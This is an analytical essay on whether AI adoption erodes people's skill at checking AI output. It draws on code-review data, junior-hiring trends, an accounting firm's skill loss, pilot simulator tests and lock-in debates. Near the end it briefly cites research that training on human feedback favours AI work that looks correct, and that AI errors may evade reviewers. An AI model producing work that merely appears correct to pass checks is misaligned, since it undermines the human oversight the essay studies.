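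Most of the evidence of decline concerns what people can do without AI, and the largest gap is how far that decline carries over to checking AI's work. A firm deciding whether to supervise its AI cares about how many errors its checkers catch. In the illustrative game between firms and workers, trained checkers catch 80% of errors, and firms stop paying for them if that rate falls below 70%. If checking skill declined by about a fifth, as unaided skill did in the study by Budzyń and colleagues, checkers would catch about 63% of errors and firms would stop supervising. If it declined by only half as much, they would catch about 72% and firms would keep supervising.

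## Do firms supervise less when checking skill is scarce?

In the illustrative game between firms and workers, firms stop supervising their AI once fewer than two thirds of workers have trained as checkers. A trap between firms and workers requires this kind of response, so if one exists, we should expect firms with few capable checkers available to check less of their AI's output and spend less on training people to check it.

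Ordinary supply and demand leads to a different prediction, that a shortage of checkers raises their pay until enough people train to end it.

Under both predictions, checking may fall at first, because firms buy less of anything that becomes scarce and expensive. The predictions differ on what happens to the reward for skill. In the game, a trained checker saves a firm 2 per task before it pays her premium of 1.5. If firms can recognise trained checkers, competition for a shrinking number of them pushes the premium up towards 2, and more people train. If firms can't recognise them and the trained share drops from 80% to 60%, firms stop supervising and trained workers earn no premium. To distinguish a trap from a temporary shortage, we therefore need to know whether skilled checkers earn more than before and whether more people are learning to check, as well as whether firms check less.

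### What would count as a test?

The ideal test would start with a change in the supply of checking skill that is unrelated to AI. For example, a licensing body might change its exam so that half as many reviewers qualify in some regions for two years. Researchers would compare firms that use the same AI in affected and unaffected regions. They would measure how much output gets an effective check, what reviewers earn and how much firms spend on training. This would take several years, because pay can rise within months but training takes longer.

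Comparing firms with many skilled checkers to firms with few would not be enough to show that scarce skill leads firms to supervise less. A firm that cares about quality may hire better checkers and also ask them to check more, so skill and supervision would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two ways checkers can become scarce. AI may produce more output for the same people to check, or the number of people able to check may fall. The first can happen immediately. The second takes years to appear, and Gan describes this prediction as untested.

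The firm whose AI produced ten times as many documents as its reviewers could check is an example of the first kind. Gan's formula for such cases also allows for checks by machines. The share of output that gets a check is

$$\phi = m + (1-m)\,\frac{V}{\kappa G},$$

where $m$ is the share that machines can check, $V$ is the available human checking time, $G$ is the amount of output and $\kappa$ is the time each item takes. If machines can check 20% and people have time for half of the rest, 60% gets a check. If output then doubles, the share falls to 40%.

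### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests per month as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

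| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers were doing at least as much as before, but each had about twice as many pull requests to handle, because the total grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. If each reviewer had kept commenting on the same number, the share with a comment would have fallen from 39% to about 19%, close to the 21% that He and colleagues observed. Lack of time is therefore enough to explain the fall in careful review, without any loss of skill. Reviewers approved most of the extra pull requests without comment, and the number of such approvals roughly doubled for the typical reviewer.

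For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. By these figures, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

This is some evidence for the first half of the prediction. When reviewers' time ran short, the company let the share of checked work fall rather than hold back its AI or add enough reviewers to keep up. But the shortage came from extra output, and nobody measured the reviewers' skill. Automated review also became widely available in the same months, so the company might have cut human review even with plenty of skilled reviewers.

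The company also did not single out AI's work for lighter checking. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the others, and they took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Careful review remained slow. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more work skipped careful review.

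### Why stable merge and revert rates don't settle the matter

The company merged 91% of pull requests before the surge and 85% afterwards, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That is reasonable, but these figures don't show that reviewers still caught as many errors.

The merge rate is the less useful of the two. It measures how many changes pass review, so a reviewer who approves everything will produce a high rate whatever the quality of the code.

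The revert rate can stay the same while review gets worse, because a revert requires someone to notice a fault and to undo the change instead of repairing it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious fault. If reviewers catch 60% of these, 20 get through, and if people later notice half of those, the company reverts 10 changes. If reviewers catch only 20%, 40 get through, and if fewer people know the code and they notice only a quarter of those, the company again reverts 10, even though twice as many faults have reached customers.

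Developers may also repair a fault and leave the original change in place. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. The records don't show whether these fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository, which is some evidence against a surge in new faults. This comparison would miss repairs by colleagues and faults that took longer to appear.

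The reviews the company dropped may also have rarely caught anything, in which case it lost little. Planting known errors before and after the surge would have shown which explanation was right.

### Thinner review elsewhere

Public software projects show a similar decline in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Pull requests with traces of AI were typically less likely to get a formal human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific people probably account for it. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for pull requests both with and without traces of AI. Reviewers seem to have spread their attention more thinly across all pull requests, as in the company that He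 and colleagues studied.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) comes closer to measuring skill, because it groups contributors by their ownership of the code, a rough guide to how well they know it. It found that 79% of the merged pull requests people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. When people used AI, pull requests from contributors with little ownership were merged faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, while the pattern was reversed for work done without AI. If projects made up for weak skill with closer supervision, we would expect contributors with little ownership to receive more scrutiny when they used AI, too. However, ownership reflects the author's knowledge, not the reviewer's, and newcomers may use AI for smaller and safer changes.

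The decline is not universal. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five AI agents it studied drew more comments on average than those from humans, even though they merged faster. These counts may overstate human review, because automated reviewers also write comments, including about half of all comments at the company that He and colleagues studied.

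A rule can maintain the number of checks even as the checks become less thorough. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, the number of reviews has kept pace with submissions at about four per paper since 2021, according to Gan. But reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers less confident in their judgements. A shortage of expert time could explain this, but Gan's data don't identify the cause.

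### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

An approval count can also mislead if people change how they supervise as they gain experience. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code, its AI agent for programming. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent take every action without individual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions.

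Yet experienced users also stopped the agent more often. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, reports that people with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and more experienced users in around 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that users change strategy as they gain experience, from approving each action before it happens to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

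If that is right, more capable people check fewer steps but may supervise better, and a firm that measured supervision by counting approvals would wrongly conclude that they supervise less. But the figures could have less reassuring explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the increase may come from people learning how to change the setting. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. The two averages may also describe different people, some of whom approve everything and never interrupt while others watch closely.

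Users may also interrupt the agent just to add an instruction, so an interruption doesn't always mean they caught an error. The study is therefore good evidence that users supervise differently as they gain experience, but it doesn't show whether experienced users catch more of the agent's mistakes.

### Are firms hiring fewer future checkers?

If firms also invest less in training, as predicted, they should hire fewer juniors, because many people learn to check by doing junior work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of US workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. Firms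 hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. The difference for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is 18 percentage points, but it falls to 9 once they account for how many workers in each occupation have degrees. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll records but only 2.2 points in the national American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero.

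Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work is a more likely cause of the fall in junior hiring than AI. The occupations that people can do from home are mostly the same ones that AI can affect, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings. They use data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from four countries. When they look at each factor alone, exposure that is two standard deviations higher predicts a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they include both, the effect of remote work remains and the effect of AI shrinks sharply, often to the point where it could be zero.

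Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to reproduce this result with their payroll data, but AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires after they accounted for remote work. They suggest the results differ because of the data, since Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and classify juniors by role, while the payroll study uses age. They also find slower growth for exposed young workers in jobs that people can't do from home.

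The timing suggests that something other than AI started the decline in junior hiring. The economist David Deming told OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the decline began about six months before ChatGPT's release. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* cites a census survey in which only 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023, nearly a year after the release. OPB also reports a New York Fed analysis in which remote work, but not AI, explained the rise in unemployment among young graduates.

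Another argument against AI as the main cause, from the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, is that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed occupations. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a clear gap by AI exposure among occupations where few workers have degrees, which weakens this argument.

AI could still have contributed later, despite the early start. The gap in the payroll data widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Remote work and AI may also work together, as the title of Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests. AI's share is unknown, but hiring fewer juniors reduces the future supply of checkers whatever the cause.

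### Would a shortage lead firms to train more juniors or fewer?

Lambert and Schindler's explanation is relevant to AI checking even if it is wrong about remote work. In their model, each junior takes up a share $\phi$ of a senior's time (not to be confused with Gan's $\phi$), and firms hire fewer juniors when supervising them costs more. Remote work increases that share. Supervision also costs more if the senior's time becomes more valuable, as it may have for the reviewers whose load doubled.

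In the model, a junior's worth to the firm depends on

$$\eta F_J - w_J - \phi F_S + \lambda\,\frac{F_S - w_S}{r+\delta_S}.$$

The first two terms are the value of her work minus her wage. The third is the cost of the senior time she needs, where $F_S$ is the value of that time. The last is what she will be worth as a senior. Here $\lambda$ is the rate at which juniors become seniors, $w_S$ is a senior's wage, $r$ is the firm's discount rate and $\delta_S$ is the rate at which seniors leave.

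A shortage of seniors raises $F_S$, which makes juniors more expensive to supervise but also more valuable as future seniors. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a junior takes 15% of a senior's time, juniors become seniors at a rate of 10% a year, seniors leave at 20% a year and the firm discounts at 10%. If senior time becomes worth 1 more and nothing else changes, a junior costs the firm 0.15 more in supervision but adds 0.33 in future value. The firm should therefore train more juniors, which corrects the shortage.

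That result depends on seniors' pay staying the same. If higher pay absorbs more than 55% of the increase in the value of their time, the gain falls below 0.15 and the firm trains fewer juniors. The rise in pay that should draw people into training can therefore remove the firm's reason to provide it. People who can learn to check at a college could still respond to the higher pay. Those who have to learn in a junior job may need to accept lower starting pay to get one.

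Pay data show only faint signs of either response. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay by age or AI exposure. Starting pay rose modestly faster for older people hired into exposed jobs. A shortage of experienced judgement would produce that pattern, but these jobs include much more than checking, and base pay leaves out bonuses and shares. For young hires, starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure. However, Lambert and Schindler cite a study by Azar and colleagues which found that starting pay for junior positions fell 6.3% at exposed firms. Juniors may have accepted lower pay in return for training, or firms may simply have wanted fewer of them.

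Gan describes two studies of a Chinese recruitment site in which employers asked for more education and experience in occupations more exposed to language models, and advertisements listed more complex skills after ChatGPT's release. This would fit Xu and colleagues' prediction that firms want fewer but more knowledgeable juniors to validate AI's answers, but the studies don't distinguish checking from other skilled work.

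Gan tried to make that distinction by scoring 19,265 descriptions of job tasks according to whether they involve producing something or judging it. If firms had begun competing for people with good judgement once AI arrived, the growth advantage of white-collar occupations that involve more judging should have increased after 2022. These occupations have grown faster than the others in every period since 2012, but that pattern did not change after 2022. This comparison would not detect changes within an occupation, such as a programmer now spending half her day on review.

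### How much of the complementarity have researchers measured?

Measuring the complementarity between skill and supervision requires data on both, and none of the studies above has both. He and colleagues measure how much people review but not how well they can do it, and the hiring studies measure neither. The threshold at which a shortage of skilled checkers would make firms give up supervision is therefore still an assumption.

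*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses surveys of more than 30,000 US employees to study whether frequent AI use goes with higher engagement at work, and whether this depends on the employer having a clear AI strategy. Across all employees, the association was 0.213 standard deviations higher where the strategy was clear. When Makridis compared the same people over time, the difference fell to 0.064, about 70% less. Comparing firms or workers at one moment can therefore overstate the complementarity between AI use and other features of a workplace. The data are self-reported and include no measure of checking skill.

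Researchers could make a similar comparison for checking, using company records like those that He and colleagues used. Suppose one of a team's five equally active reviewers leaves for reasons unrelated to AI. If the others carry on as before, the number of careful reviews falls by 20%. A larger fall would suggest that losing a skilled checker had made the team less willing to check, while a smaller fall would suggest that the others had taken on some of her reviews. The records would also show whether the team trained a replacement.

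## Has low-skill automation been locked in before?

Low skill is locked in when it persists after the original reason for neglecting it has gone. A team that checks less after losing a reviewer may be checking carefully again a year later, so an early decline isn't enough to show lock-in. Accountants and pilots automated parts of their work long before language models existed, and their experience can help show whether low skill lasts.

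### What would count as harmful lock-in?

Suppose that few people in a profession can still check its AI, and the AI then loses its advantage, perhaps because it becomes more expensive or makes more mistakes on harder work. What happens next depends on why skill was low:

| Why skill was low | Skill after AI loses its advantage | Would firms and workers jointly gain from restoring it? |
|---|---|---|
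| Low skill was the only equilibrium while AI had the advantage | Recovers | Yes, and they do so |
| The same, but people relearn slowly | Recovers after years | Yes, and they are doing so |
| The skill is no longer worth having | Stays low | No |
| Harmful lock-in | Stays low | Yes, but nobody starts |

To identify harmful lock-in, researchers have to follow a profession for longer than it takes to relearn the skill, and to compare the costs of staying in the low-skill state with those of leaving it.

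In the illustrative checking game, an economy that had lost its checkers did not get them back when the AI's error rate returned to 15%, although supervision by trained workers would then have saved 3.25 per task. That saving excludes the cost of the change itself, such as retraining people in mid-career and rebuilding firms' processes. If the change cost 3 per task, firms and workers would jointly gain by paying for it. If it cost 4, the economy would be just as stuck, but the change would cost more than it saved. Someone who saw only that the checkers were missing could not tell which case applied.

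### The dispute over the typewriter keyboard

The best-known claim of lock-in is about the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985, the economic historian Paul David argued that typists were stuck with it even though August Dvorak had designed a much better layout. Nobody learned the Dvorak layout because the machines were hard to find, and they were hard to find because nobody had learned it. The checking game is circular in the same way, with checkers in place of typists and supervised jobs in place of machines. The economist Brian Arthur modelled the general case, in which a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, so a small early lead can decide which technology wins.

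Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accept that early events can have lasting effects but argue that not every such effect is a market failure. A lasting choice may be as good as any other. It may also turn out worse than an alternative whose merits nobody could have known at the time, which is regrettable but does not mean people chose badly. They see a real inefficiency only where people could have recognised and reached a better outcome but did not. By this standard, a profession that stopped checking a reliable AI and later met errors nobody could have foreseen would not have been harmfully locked in.

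They also count the cost of organising a joint change. If that cost exceeds the benefit of the change, no better alternative was really available. This is logical, but it makes harmful lock-in very hard to prove, because a sceptic can always attribute a persistent loss to coordination costs that nobody has measured. The argument is useful only if researchers estimate those costs separately, for example from training hours and lost output.

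In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) accused the sceptics of circular reasoning. The economist Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not adopted the better keyboard. David replied that this test assumes that markets correct their own failures, which is what it is meant to prove.

He is right about changes that help only if other people change too. In such cases nobody switches, whether the loss from not switching is large or zero. But a company with 3,000 typists can buy its own keyboards and train its own staff. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, David had also repeated a claim that retraining pays for itself within ten days of starting. If that were true, the company could have gained without waiting for anyone else, so the fact that it didn't switch is some evidence that the gain was small.

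The same reasoning applies to AI. If a large bank could train staff to check AI output, pays for its own errors and still trains no one, the skill may not be worth its cost, unless the bank's managers plan only a year or two ahead. But a small firm that hires from a shared pool of workers might do nothing even if everyone would gain if they all changed together.

David also asked why only one side should carry the burden of proof. The sceptics wanted evidence that the losses were large, but they had not shown that the losses were small. Either claim requires an estimate of how the economy would have developed on the other path, which nobody can observe. David therefore argued that, to show path dependence, it is enough to show that several stable paths were open and that people did not choose between them with the later consequences in mind. Showing market failure as well requires evidence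 that the same feedback kept prices from guiding people to the efficient path.

David's modest standard is sensible for historians, but meeting it does not establish harm. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for an exit from low skill needs at least a rough estimate of the loss.

Railways are a clearer example of lock-in than keyboards. *Path dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, lists three conditions from David's early work: the parts of a system have to fit together, a common technique becomes more valuable as more people use it, and investments are hard to undo. A railway rarely changes gauge unless its neighbours do, because its trains could no longer run on their tracks. A firm that checks its AI, by contrast, can still trade with firms that don't. It depends on them only indirectly, through the supply of trained people, so the pressure to conform is probably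 weaker.

### An accounting firm that lost a skill and rebuilt it

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. They looked at the skill of accounting for fixed assets, such as clients' buildings and machines. Accountants spread the cost of each asset over several years, but the amounts reported to the tax office can differ from those in the client's accounts. Someone has to track the difference, because a mismatch that builds up over several years is hard to trace to its source.

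In 2008, the firm bought a program that did this work. It calculated the amounts, produced reports in the tax office's own format and suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask. The accountants remained legally responsible for the reports but gradually stopped examining them. One recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all". Another copied the program's suggested answers when replying to the tax office. The accountants rarely looked at the program's explanations of its calculations.

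Managers had seen some risk in this and made one accountant responsible for attending outside training and passing on the lessons. But they only encouraged the others to attend, and nobody tested their skills. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a loop in which good results made managers less inclined to enforce training, which let skills fade further. Nobody noticed the decline because the program hardly ever failed.

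The firm replaced the program in 2015 because managers wanted a single accounting system. Their reason had nothing to do with the accountants' skills, so the program's removal resembles an experiment. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The colleague who had kept up the knowledge soon left.

Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the tax and accounting figures. The old program had always done this, and the accountants had not known it was necessary. The firm had to call in consultants from the program's vendor to trace the errors and correct the reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

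The accountants asked for the automation back, but their managers thought people should have this knowledge themselves. The accountants studied the tax rules and the old program's manual, and worked out its logic from old client files and spreadsheets. The firm ran workshops on example cases, made outside courses compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. By the middle of 2017, about two years after the withdrawal, their skills were clearly improving. The firm then tried to automate some of the repetitive work again, this time keeping the knowledge within the team.

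This is evidence against lock-in within a single firm, since the accountants regained their skill once the automation was gone. However, they did not choose to relearn, and would have returned to automation if they could. The case therefore shows that people can rebuild a skill when ordered to, but not that they would do so voluntarily once a tool lost its advantage.

The firm could also learn from others. The vendor still had experts, other organisations offered courses, and the head of the department knew the work well. The firm's recovery is therefore weak evidence about an economy in which checking skill has become scarce everywhere.

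The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, which began in November 2016, after the firm had stopped using the program. Nobody tested the accountants' skills before, during or after its use. Two of the accountants had joined around when the firm bought the program and had never learned the finer points, so some of the "recovery" was these two learning them for the first time.

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, points out that a loss of skill can remain invisible while the automation works. That makes cases of low skill hard to count. A survey of accounting firms in 2014 would probably have found nothing wrong at this one. The same paper notes that other studies of business software disagree. Some found that workers lost skills, and others found that they gained new ones, such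 as a better understanding of the software.

It is also unclear whether the firm was worse off overall. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and blamed complacency for the trouble. The study gives no figures for the labour saved or the cost of the repair. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that keeping everyone in practice would have taken 20 working days a year, or 140 over seven years, and would have avoided 300 days spent on errors and retraining. Judged in advance, practice would have been worthwhile only if the chance of losing the program in those seven years was above about 47%. The firm may regret what happened without having made a bad decision, a possibility that Liebowitz and Margolis warn about.

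### What happened to pilots' skills?

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades, and they have to take over when it fails. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

Their ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even though only two of the 16 ever practised with the relevant automation fully off. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight. The researchers took away the flight computer and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons, as all of them had learned to do early in their careers:

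| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Identify the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

The exercise also included altitude and speed targets, and only one pilot completed all of it without an error. The pilots still knew how to operate the equipment. Most of their serious mistakes came from losing track of where they were and what had to happen next.

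Another part of the experiment tested something closer to the skill of checking. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the automatic warnings and made some instruments show false readings. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but they had more trouble finding the cause and responding correctly. When the altimeter was faulty, five of them did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

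The experiment does not show how much skill the pilots had lost, because they had not taken the same test earlier in their careers. An older experiment, which Casner and colleagues describe, fills part of this gap. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported training pilots to a good standard, stopping them from flying for four months and retesting them. Manual control held up well, but memory for procedures and awareness of the aircraft's position declined significantly. Reviewing AI output is probably more like these mental tasks than like handling the controls, so skill at it may also fade quickly.

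An outside expert told Inside Science that sixteen pilots was a reasonable number because realistic simulator studies are so expensive, but such a small sample still limits the precision of the estimates.

### Does required practice keep pilots skilled?

In aviation, unlike at the accounting firm, regulators set a minimum amount of practice. According to Casner and colleagues, the rules reflect the early research on forgetting. A pilot without passengers is allowed to fly by sight after almost two years of not flying. For instrument flying, which is more demanding, the limit is six months.

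Such rules can break the loop between low skill and low demand for it, because airlines can't drop recent practice when business is slow. But they work only if the required practice uses the skill they are meant to preserve. The 16 pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, but none had practised navigating by radio beacons alone, because the flight computer did it for them. A rule that required AI reviewers to approve a certain number of documents each month could fail in the same way.

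Evidence on more specific practice is weak. Seven of the pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, and they handled the faulty instruments no better than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse the same few familiar failures, which would not prepare pilots for new ones. But with groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The training was also self-reported and not randomly assigned. A convincing test would give some pilots regular practice with unfamiliar faults and compare them with others a year later.

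Casner and colleagues also propose that pilots could keep their skills by following closely what the automation does. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts drifted more often from the flight made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. This fits the idea that active supervision is a form of practice. However, the researchers measured attention during the test, so the distracted pilots may have made more mistakes that day without having lost more skill over the years. They also question how long anyone can keep watching a system that seldom fails.

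The aviation evidence shows skills fading unevenly in a profession that still employs skilled people and requires them to supervise. It can't show lock-in, because airlines never gave up the automation.

### Did Britain stay in its low-skill equilibrium?

The British case from 1988 concerns a whole economy, and enough time has passed to see what followed. *The UK as a Technological Follower* (Blundell, Green and Jin, 2021) reports that the share of people with a university degree tripled between 1993 and 2015, while the extra pay that graduates earned hardly changed. If employers had no use for more skilled people, tripling the supply should have pushed that extra pay down.

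Blundell and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which firms choose between a centralised and a decentralised organisation. On a natural reading of this model, more firms would have reorganised to make use of graduates as they became more plentiful. Although the paper is about graduate wages, it supports one half of the older thesis's low-skill circle, the idea that firms adapt to the skills of the workforce. But it also suggests that an increase in the supply of graduates could move the economy a long way, which is hard to reconcile with a deep trap.

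*Human capital and productivity* (2021) is less optimistic, and argues that demand for high skills in Britain lags behind supply and that more education is necessary but not sufficient to raise demand. The two views are compatible if many graduates do well while others work in jobs that make little use of their education, because the average graduate wage premium can stay flat despite that split.

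Even on the pessimistic view, Britain had moved away from the state that Finegold and Soskice described. In the scheme Sissons sets out, a high supply of skills with low demand is a *skills surplus*, not a low-skill equilibrium. People have learned skills that employers don't use, which is a serious problem, but not one caused by people failing to learn. However, degrees are not the same as skills, and Sissons notes that researchers often measure only qualifications.

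Researchers have since looked for low-skill equilibria in particular industries and places. The evidence of persistence is also thin here, partly because most studies compare places at a single point in time. By that measure, some region will always rank at the bottom, even if skills improve everywhere. Sissons calls for more research on whether and how local economies change their position.

Sissons also cites work by Buchanan and colleagues, who found that attempts to raise skills met quiet resistance where employers and governments were broadly satisfied with the status quo. This may explain why some low-skill industries last, but it is not a coordination failure, because these employers don't want to change.

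Later research therefore has not confirmed that Britain as a whole was locked in. It doesn't rule this out either, because governments expanded education on a scale that individual firms and workers could not have.

### Firms that brought people back after automating

The best test of lock-in with AI would be a profession that lost access to it for longer than it takes to relearn the work. An outage of a few hours is too short because people expect the system to return. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial came closer. It withdrew the software for months and found no significant loss of skill afterwards. But the researchers decided when the 13 doctors stopped using the software, so the trial could not show whether a hospital would have chosen to stop.

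Some firms have chosen to bring people back. Abdel-Fattah (2026), in *Fired by AI, Rehired by Reality*, a think-tank paper that relies on public reporting, describes four of them:

| Firm | What it had automated | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia | Customer calls, with a voice bot | Reversed the loss of 45 customer-service jobs |
| Klarna | Customer support | Began recruiting human agents again |
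| IBM | About 94% of routine personnel requests | Announced plans to triple entry-level hiring in the US |
| Ford | Part of its quality control | Rehired 350 experienced engineers |

The bank and Klarna, a payments company, restored customer service jobs. People in these jobs answer the questions that AI handles badly, which is different from finding errors in its answers. Firms can probably also train them much faster than they can train engineers or doctors. Restoring these jobs is therefore weak evidence that a firm could rebuild checking skill. Klarna's reversal may also have been partial. Abdel-Fattah classifies it as a complete return of staff to their old roles, but reports only that the company was recruiting again after shrinking from 5,500 employees to 3,400.

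IBM's plan could matter more for oversight in the long run, because today's beginners may later become checkers, depending on the work they get. The announcement covers how many people IBM will hire but doesn't say what they will learn.

Ford comes closest to restoring checking skill. According to Abdel-Fattah, its automated system compared products with written specifications but missed problems that experienced engineers would have recognised. Vehicle quality fell and warranty claims rose, so Ford brought the engineers back. If this account is right, it helped that Ford itself paid for the errors and could rehire people who still had the skill instead of having to rebuild it. A firm that discovered the same problem 20 years later might find that those people had retired and that nobody had replaced them.

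Even in these four cases, the firms kept their AI. They changed how they divided work between people and machines, but the original advantage of automation remained. The known cases are also probably skewed toward successful rehiring, because a company that rehires 350 engineers makes news, while one that looks for engineers and can't find any may say nothing.

Abdel-Fattah found no public evidence of a reversal at Amazon, Salesforce or Shopify, and suggests that they may be at an earlier stage or that more of their work may be suitable for automation. Lock-in could also explain the lack of rehiring, but distinguishing it from the other two explanations would require evidence on errors and on the cost of restoring skilled staff.

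None of these cases meets the standard for harmful lock-in with AI. The accounting firm recovered, pilots never gave up their automation, Britain's supply of graduates grew, and the firms that reversed course could still find people to hire. This is only weak evidence that lock-in won't happen. AI has kept improving since firms began to adopt it widely, so its advantage has rarely disappeared in the way the test requires. Most experienced workers also learned their skills before they had AI.

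## What could prevent or reverse a low-skill outcome?

Preserving checking skill is useful only if people still need to check AI's work, and better AI may remove that need. In the checking game, once the AI's error rate falls below 6.875%, firms would be right to stop checking and workers to learn other skills.

Human checks can also make the results worse. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people trying to detect deception were right only 76% of the time, even with help from a model that was right 90% of the time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. The pair did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, and 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was better. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*,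 ran a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases. AI helped the clinicians, but the AI alone had the highest average score. That difference could be due to chance.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the analysis of 106 experiments found no overall loss or gain in its 2022–23 studies. This weakens the claim that human involvement usually does harm, but people may still add nothing where AI is clearly better. The objection is probably right for many routine tasks.

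### When a rare error still justifies a check

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the error rate multiplied by the loss from each error. With the game's other numbers unchanged, trained checkers are worth their cost to society when the average loss from errors exceeds about 3.44 per task. To reach that threshold at an error rate of 1%, each error would have to cause a loss of about 344 instead of 50, and at 0.1% about 3,440. A wrong drug dose could cause a loss that large, but a wrong date in an internal memo would not. If firms give AI more important work as it improves, the average loss per task may not fall.

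The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on AI-generated research, gives two reasons: AI's errors may not resemble the human mistakes that reviewers know, and training on human feedback favours work that looks correct.

This reply to the objection works only if human checkers are skilled enough to catch errors that others miss, because a reviewer who can't see the errors adds nothing. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested one form of AI assistance on 122 questions the AI was unsure about. The assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points where the AI was right, but made no significant difference where it was wrong. In those cases, 61% of people adopted the wrong suggestion.

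### How reliable is AI on long tasks?

AI agents now carry out tasks with dozens of steps, and their success rates have risen faster than their reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and introduced technical faults. Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately in simulated customer service and barely at all on general office-type tasks.

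A firm could check its AI's work far less if it knew where the AI would fail. Newer models' average confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But on the general tasks, their confidence was no better than older models' at distinguishing successes from failures, and for some recent models it was worse. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

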